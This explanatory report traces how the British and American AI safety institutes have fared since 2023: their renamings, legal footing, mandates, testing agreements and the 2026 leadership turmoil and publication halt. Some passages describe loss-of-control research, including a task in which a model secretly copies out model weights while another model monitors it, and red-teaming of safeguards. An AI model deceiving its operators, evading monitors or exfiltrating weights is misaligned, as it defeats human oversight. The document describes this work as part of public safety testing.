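# How durable are the British and American AI safety institutes? Politics, money and mandate since the 2025 renamings

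## What are the British and American AI safety institutes, and on what authority do they work?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before the public can use them. Each began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The American centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. This followed an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

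The institutes test large general-purpose models built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies also test their own models, but British ministers gave two reasons for government testing in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the firms that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which the department thought only governments could provide. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have since set up similar bodies.

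### Two foundings in one week

The British institute grew out of a smaller team, the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created in April 2023. Markson, in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, calls the taskforce a "government start-up". It aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), described the change as a move into "a more permanent structure" in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee.

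The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The Taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, stayed with policy officials in the department. Ministers gave the institute the jobs of evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on making them safe, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report, almost eight months after the team had started work, that it had begun testing models before release.

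The American institute dates from the same week. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was at the Bletchley summit, then announced a US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the institute more standards work than its British counterpart had. It was to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for new risks. It was also to evaluate the most advanced models, the work for which both bodies are now best known.

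### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its public release. Developers let the institutes examine their models under voluntary testing agreements and have no legal obligation to do so. In 2023 the leading companies pledged "priority access" to the British Taskforce, and the government asked them to extend it to the institute. AISI's work still depends on such agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The American centre also works through voluntary agreements with developers, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*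 lists among its tasks.

Once they have access, the testers look for two things. One is what the model can do, including how much easier it would make it to break into a computer network or misuse biology or chemistry. The British programme of 2023 also covers loss of control, meaning abilities that could let a system escape human supervision by deceiving its operators, copying itself, adapting when people try to intervene, or helping to build a more powerful successor. The American centre's current list is shorter. It gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the centre should focus on, and limits the centre to unclassified evaluations. Under an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

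The other thing is whether the safeguards hold. A model may have learned a good deal of dangerous chemistry and still be fairly safe to release if it reliably refuses to share it, so testers try to make it misbehave. In the British description these attempts range from automated or hand-crafted attacks on the complete system to close study of single safeguard components. Testers draw on outside specialists, including the defence and intelligence services, and on the government's own supercomputers. (The 2023 plan had a further strand, on social harms such as bias and manipulation, which the institute expected to study partly after release.)

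The findings then go back to the developer. In remarks printed by Computer Weekly, Narayan described the purpose as working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are widely used. Developers publish some of the results in system cards, which they issue with new models to describe their abilities and tests. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared several of these cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with dozens of such discoveries in all, but their figure comes from the annual report of the institute's own department.

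The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ruled out a pass/fail test from the start. The institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would bear no responsibility for a decision to release one. This was partly because evaluators can underestimate what a system is able to do. Their tests can provide good evidence that a system has a dangerous ability, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

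The institutes need no agreement to test models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, because anyone can download and run them. The American centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The AI Security Institute tested the same model and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks, and found that both performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So an institute that lost every agreement could still study models a few months behind the frontier, but it would no longer have access to the leading ones before their release.

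### What neither body can do

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that AISI is not a regulator. The committee warns that companies which cooperate only by choice can still launch a model without showing it to the institute first, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when the institute disputes their view that a model is safe. In 2024, Computer Weekly wrote that an earlier Commons committee was concerned about reports that AISI had failed to get some models for the tests developers had agreed to at Bletchley.

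Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. A legal analysis on Mondaq points out that a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, so participation may be close to mandatory in practice. But that pressure comes from the White House, and the American centre has no means of applying it.

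Neither body can block a release. The MPs list ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The American centre has no such power either, but the Commerce Department, which houses it, has stopped models. In 2026 the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

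The American centre cannot fine companies either, because neither they nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to heed it. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety in a story that ran in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Federal road-safety officials crash-test vehicles, publish the data and use it to set national standards, but no similar process turns AI test results into rules. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had no power to order companies to accept AISI's help with independent evaluation. When he warned at the end of November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, he offered them that help and asked them to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

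### The legal footing

No act of Parliament created AISI. Sunak announced it, and Donelan presented its founding document to Parliament as a command paper, which ministers use to publish policy and which doesn't change the law. The institute's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It therefore has no legal existence of its own, and a minister could close it or change its work without a vote in Parliament. The founding paper promised an institution "established for the long-term", but that promise doesn't bind the next government. The Labour government that followed undertook to put the institute on a statutory footing, as SCL reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier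 AI.

The American centre has no statute of its own either, and in January 2025 it appeared to lose what authority it had. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back in office. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) described the future of the institute, which then had about 30 people, as uncertain.

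The American institute survived the revocation of President Biden's order because the order had never created it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, explained in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* that the Commerce Department had set it up within NIST under the department's own longstanding powers. The department's announcement of Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, seems to contradict this, because it stated that the institute existed "at the direction of President Biden" to support duties under his order. The two accounts are compatible. Biden's order gave the department a reason to set up the institute, but the department already had the power to do so and kept that power after the order was revoked.

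Congress had also given NIST work of this kind well before Biden's order. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs the agency to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop a framework for managing AI risks, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 adds testbeds and research on AI-enabled cybersecurity. Both acts predate the institute, so neither obliges NIST to keep it, but they give NIST a legal basis for doing the same work. Congress also put $10 million into the 2024 budget specifically to start the institute, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. Cancelling Biden's order does not cancel that appropriation.

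Another part of Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make developers report their plans to train powerful models and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office, and Trump's freeze on new regulation then stopped it. The compulsory part of American oversight ended with the order, but the voluntary part did not depend on the order and continued.

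None of this protected the institute. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and to suspend or withdraw whatever conflicted with his new policy. The Commerce Department could have closed the institute then, because no statute required the department to keep it open. A month later, after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST, Fortune (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for anyway". That forecast was wrong, but it was understandable because the institute's survival depended on the department's choice.

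### Seven things an institute can lose

Political durability is the extent to which an institute keeps its existence, mandate, money, staff, influence, model access and freedom to publish when governments or their priorities change. An institute can lose some of these while keeping others, so closure is only the most visible way for a government to undo it. No single party controls all seven.

Existence means that the unit is still there, under whatever name. The American centre survived the revocation of 2025. Mandate is the list of risks and tasks on which the staff may work. Neither country's legislature has fixed it, so ministers or officials can rewrite it without a new law. Money comes from the department's budget in Britain and from yearly decisions of Congress in the United States, so the administration does not fully control the American centre's funding. Staff means the number of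 people, their skill and who leads them. Staff are hard to keep even under a friendly government, because AI companies pay better, and can be lost very quickly under a less friendly one. In April 2026 the White House removed the American centre's newly chosen head, Collin Burns, four days into the job.

Access to models depends first on the companies that develop them. The British institute's access also depends on the US government, because most of the leading developers are American. Narayan conceded this in October 2026, when he told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

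Freedom to publish is the ability to release findings that a minister or a company would prefer to keep quiet. Without it, neither the public nor the legislature can judge the work. Influence is whether the people who decide about AI take notice of what the testers find. It is the hardest of the seven to measure, and an institute can lose it without any formal decision. Transformer judged in July 2026 that the American centre was not under threat and was still testing frontier models, but that the administration had sidelined it.

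## What did the 2025 renamings change?

Both institutes survived the 2025 renamings and stayed in the same departments, but politicians rewrote their mandates. How much the mandates changed is less clear, because the British minister announced a change of focus and promised in the same press release that the work would stay the same. The founding texts of 2023 and the announcements of 2025 are short enough to compare task by task, and both can be checked against the work the staff did in the following months.

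### The Paris summit

Britain renamed its institute three days after the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The first two were small and kept to safety, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. France invited about 100 countries, modelled the event on the UN climate conferences, and used it to attract money and present its own AI strategy. The United States and Britain did not sign the closing declaration, as Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported, although one of its priorities was AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy".

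The American institute's technical staff did not attend the Paris AI summit. The Trump administration had cancelled their trips, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). It had also cancelled trips for other Commerce and Homeland Security officials, so the decision may not have been about the institute. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order less than three weeks before, and reports of mass dismissals at NIST soon followed. The institute "narrowly" avoided major cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. For about four months before the renaming, nobody outside the administration could be sure that the institute would continue to exist.

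### What Kyle announced in Munich

On 14 February Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. He also narrowed one part of its founding programme, the tests for effects on society. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

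Bias had been part of the institute's mandate. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the effects to test for, and suggested research on how to find bias in training data. The department had never assigned the institute any work on freedom of speech, which Kyle also ruled out. The nearest items in its 2023 paper were disinformation campaigns and the effects of AI on democracy.

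He also described the decision in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the press release he spoke of a "renewed focus" and said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a better label for priorities that the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, still the chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. This is true of weapons and cyber-attacks, which came first in the founding paper's list, but less true of the rest of the list. The AI Safety Institute had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. It is not clear how much of that work dealt with bias, and the renaming may have narrowed the mandate more than it changed the daily work.

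In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) said his department would instead address bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies, and its work on AI assurance. As he described them, neither would test the most advanced models for bias before release, so on this evidence no one took over that task when the institute dropped it.

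Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, made a similar complaint. Quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he welcomed the work on crime but objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

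Kyle added more to the institute's work than he removed. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Most of this extended commitments in the founding paper, which already covered "cyber-criminality" and promised to draw on the defence and intelligence services. Fraud and child sexual abuse images were newly named.

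Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. The founding paper already covered openly available systems, but without this emphasis on their origin. In his speech, published in full as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he added that Britain could not discuss the results publicly and would share them with its allies. That sounded like a retreat from 2023, when the department had promised to make the institute's work available to the world. But the AI Security Institute has since published test results on Chinese models.

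### What "security" covers

The new name does not settle what the institute may study, because "security" has several meanings in this field. The department's 2023 paper defined AI security narrowly, as the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. Under that definition, testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent would fall outside the institute's remit. The same paper used *AI safety* as the broad term, covering both deliberate and accidental harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), an academic paper, instead divides the terms by cause, assigning unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. Under that division, the renamed institute could still study whether models help people make nerve agents, but not whether a model might slip out of its operators' control.

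Kyle followed neither definition and used "security" for any serious AI risk that bears on national security or crime, including loss of control. Readers of the press release alone would not have known that he included loss of control, because its examples are weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse. But in the speech he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". His letter and written statement make the point more mildly. Both cite the warning in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

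The difference matters because an institute that studied only misuse would miss the technical risks of the AI systems themselves. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responded to the British announcement in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. It compared studying only misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. The group did not object to the new name, or to an American copy of it, provided that the institutes kept studying both misuse and technical risks. That condition is a fair test for both countries, and applying it requires evidence of what the institutes do as well as what they say.

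### What the British staff did next

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in early May 2025, and the trade association techUK (2025) summarised it on 6 May. The agenda names six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can be used for good or for weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias is not one of them, but manipulation and persuasion, which the founding paper had listed next to bias as effects on society, now have their own area.

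Research on loss of control continued under the heading of autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether models could get around the measures meant to restrain them, and whether they had any tendency to try. They had built a set of 50 tasks that measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model must secretly copy out the weights of an AI model while doing a legitimate job, and another language model checks for signs of the copying. None of this behaviour requires a human attacker, so it isn't misuse in the ordinary sense.

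The work on crime was more modest at first. The institute and other parts of government wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without being caught. Staff reworded or repeated the requests to make a large set and put them to a range of models. A language model then graded each response as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and single questions, and measured whether a model would comply, not whether its answer would help a criminal.

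The institute also took on more work to prevent loss of control, whereas the founding paper had mostly planned to measure the risk of it. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs on two teams. The control team designs safeguards that should hold even if an AI system tries to defeat them. The alignment team studies how to make systems pursue what people intend. The institute wanted both because, on its current understanding, control methods stop being reliable once systems pass some level of ability. Its alignment team wrote more bluntly, in a post on the forum LessWrong, that no known technical safeguards are reliable past artificial general intelligence.

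Support for research on safer AI systems grew after the word "safety" was removed from the AI Security Institute's name. A Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered academics and non-profit bodies grants of up to £200,000 for research on making AI safer and more secure. By February 2026 the institute also had a separate Alignment Project, for which it and outside partners had put together £27 million and chosen 60 projects. The department had not included alignment in its 2023 examples of research on safer systems.

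Later work covers the same range. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has separate chapters on loss of control and on societal impacts. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

The rebranding removed bias, the concern that British campaigners raised most sharply, from the AI Security Institute's scope, but the institute still works on other social effects. Its *Navigating the uncharted* describes a programme on how people and organisations use advanced AI, and on the harm that can follow. Some critics therefore overstated the change. For example, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the rebranding removed "civil society concerns" from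 the institute's scope and gave the people affected by AI less opportunity to contest it.

AI Now, an American research institute often critical of the AI industry, saw the renaming as a turn towards defence. In its statement, chief AI scientist Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in the armed forces and intelligence services. She welcomed any investigation of the risks, since such models have security flaws and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from them. But she feared that superficial tests would lead to their approval for military use too early.

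The published agenda supports this reading only in part. It describes defence bodies as partners who know about threats, and Kyle's letter gives the laboratory the job of helping to assess what models can do in dual-use science. None of the agenda's six areas is the safety of the armed forces' own AI. But the agenda omits the details of the dual-use science work and acknowledges that the institute cannot publish its full methods and aims, so the agenda alone cannot rule out her reading.

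Khlaaf's demand that testing be insulated from partnerships with industry is more convincing. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to find uses for AI in public services and the economy. A different government unit negotiated it, but the agreement gave ministers a commercial interest in a company whose models their institute tests.

### What Lutnick announced in June

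Before the American institute was renamed, Axios reported that the administration planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. According to an Axios source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the centre would keep largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

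Lutnick presented the decision as a break with the past. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd because the institute had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone. Yet national security is also the main reason for testing models in the list of tasks that follows.

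The centre kept the institute's testing role, and would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It also kept the work on guidelines and voluntary standards with the rest of NIST. Lutnick's list leaves out two tasks that were in the US Department of Commerce's founding announcement, authenticating AI-generated content and providing test environments for outside researchers. The department had named universities and civil society among the institute's partners in 2023, whereas in 2025 Lutnick named other government bodies and AI companies. He also made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government.

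Lutnick also changed how the department described the risks. The 2023 announcement spoke of "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts". He replaced both with "demonstrable risks", the term the centre's list still uses. The new term rules out very little and leaves a good deal of discretion to whoever runs or oversees the centre. They could read it strictly and exclude loss of control, because no one can demonstrate a disaster that has not happened. They could also include it, because the skills a model would need to escape control are measurable, as the British replication tests show, and Lutnick gave cyber, biological and chemical risks only as examples.

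The study of rivals was the largest addition. Lutnick asked the centre to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. He also told it to look for foreign influence and security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider control a system or make it misbehave. This work is technically close to safety research, because testers look for hidden behaviour in both. Lutnick mentioned covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although he also wanted the centre to find vulnerabilities in American ones.

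The new text departs furthest from the old on the institute's international role. In May 2024 Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, announced a global network of safety institutes (US Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The American institute was to convene its counterparts near San Francisco and strengthen its collaborations with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office. Lutnick instructed the centre to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American "dominance" of international standards. The European AI Office, a research partner in 2024, also helps to enforce the European Union's AI Act, whose rules the centre might have to oppose under the new instructions.

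### Same mission or new priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation stressed how much had survived. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes its president, Brad Carson, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group had campaigned for the institute, so it had a reason to call the outcome a success. It also pointed out that NIST's work on advanced AI had begun under the first Trump administration, which made the centre easier for Republicans to regard as their own. Carson asked Congress to give the centre enough money and authority, and did not claim that it was secure.

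By contrast, Paulo Carvao, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries (Carvao, 2025). He thought the wording was evidence of this because the way officials describe an institution reflects what they think it is for.

Carson was right about the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders might inspect AI companies, cites posts in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe working with the American centre, under its new name, and with the British institute to make their systems more secure. So developers kept cooperating after June 2025. The centre also acted on its new instruction to examine foreign models, later assessing China's GLM-5.2.

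Carvao's case is stronger on the purpose of that testing and who would benefit from it. Civil society disappeared from the list of partners, and defending American companies against other governments' rules replaced cooperation with those governments. These are changes of priority even if the same people run the same tests. He is less convincing on speed, because the centre had no power to delay or speed up a release before or after the renaming.

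NIST's later renaming of a related body suggests that names alone are an unreliable guide to a body's remit. At the end of May 2026 it removed "Safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises it on measuring AI. The new aims were innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Yet the six working groups listed in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* include one on risks and impacts, one on chemical and biological security, and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. An administration hostile to the word "safety" thus allowed work on bias, which Britain's Labour government had removed from its own institute's remit. It is unclear how much the consortium will do, since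 NIST had published no record of the old one's meetings or achievements.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, groups both renamings with the change in the summits' titles from "Safety" to "Action" and then "Impact". It grants that each change had its own cause, but interprets them all as part of a shift away from treating pre-release checks for catastrophic risks as the main public concern. This is a fair account of how governments talked, but the British institute kept testing models before release and expanded its research on loss of control. By the Center for AI Policy's test, the British mandate covers both misuse and the dangers of the systems themselves. The American one clearly covers misuse and leaves most of the rest to officials' discretion.

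| Task | British institute, February 2025 | American centre, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Kept | Kept, through voluntary agreements and unclassified tests |
| Chemical, biological and cyber risks | Kept, with closer defence and cyber partnerships | Made the leading examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of control | Kept, with more research on control and alignment | Named in neither the founding nor the renaming announcement |
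| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Named in neither announcement |
| Other effects on society | Kept, as human influence and societal resilience | "Known impacts" dropped from the text |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | Added, with a team shared with the Home Office | Not named |
| Technical standards | Never a main task | Kept, as voluntary standards, with American "dominance" as an aim |
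| Authenticating AI-generated content | Never a main task | Dropped from the list |
| Test environments for outside researchers | Never a main task | Dropped from the list |
| Foreign models | Given more emphasis: models "wherever they come from" | Added: adversaries' systems, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work with other governments | Kept, with results shared among allies | Network-building dropped from the list; resisting foreign regulation added |

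## What has happened to the American centre since June 2025?

For ten months after its renaming as CAISI, the American centre mostly did what Lutnick had asked. It tested Chinese models, published the results and helped other agencies to buy and use AI. Then the White House began to intervene, removing the centre's new head in April 2026. In June, according to press reports, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. By November the centre had been renamed again and had no permanent director.

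### Chinese models, AI agents and federal purchasing

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies to carry out. The plan told NIST, including the centre, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and plans for responding to incidents would cover AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quoted this instruction to a NIST workshop in May 2026. The task led to the most substantial document that the centre published in the autumn of 2026, though it had looked minor in 2025.

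The centre's most visible work was on Chinese models. It reported on DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. In November the centre evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the centre tests models. Staff downloaded the model's weights and ran it on the centre's own cloud servers, so the tests did not depend on Z.ai's service. They judged it as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and as capable at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These gaps are consistent with the British estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months.

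Z.ai had made the bolder claim that its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. The centre could check this because it had built a test that no developer had seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On the centre's private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was well behind even Opus 4.6 on that test.

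The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests that staff typed in, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models. The centre warned that these results understate the risk, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

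The centre also took on work with no direct link to dangerous capabilities. It started a standards initiative for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, so that agents from different companies would be secure and work together. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) says the agreement is meant to help agencies assess AI tools before and after adopting them. The centre also signed an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. This work gave other agencies a practical reason to value the centre, whatever they thought about catastrophic risks.

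### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. His dismissal is well established, since Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also reported that the director had been "hired and then fired within days". The reason is less certain. Transformer wrote that people attributed the dismissal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, but did not say who those people were. That explanation is plausible because the government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its AI.

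Whatever the motive, the dismissal made the post harder to fill. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at a handful of companies. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. If a quarrel between the White House and a company can disqualify that company's former staff, there are fewer candidates, and those who remain have reason to wonder how long they would keep the job.

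Chris Fall was director by early May. The Associated Press reported that he resigned after "a few months". Transformer still described him as the centre's lead in July, so he left between then and early November. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The Associated Press also mentioned other departures but gave no number.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. According to Edwards (2026), *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Evaluators from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

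The agreements also covered testing in classified settings. But Lutnick's list limits the centre to leading unclassified evaluations, and under Trump's June order the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified benchmarks, so it is unclear how much classified testing the centre's staff still do.

NIST also stated that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but did not list them. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses dangerous requests. The evaluations of Chinese models account for only a few of the 40, so most of the testing seems to have stayed out of public view even before the June halt.

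Later in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the three agreements. Testing appears to have continued, although the removal could have meant that the agreements had ended. Two people familiar with the centre's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it always had. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, published that month, also gives scores for versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the public cannot obtain, with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. These scores prove that the centre had privileged access to some leading models, but not that the three agreements remained in force, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was a party to them.

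### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to quickly develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI, according to a House Republican Policy Committee summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

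The first objection from Congress came from the president's own party. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He asked them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, because it helped American developers compete, and praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

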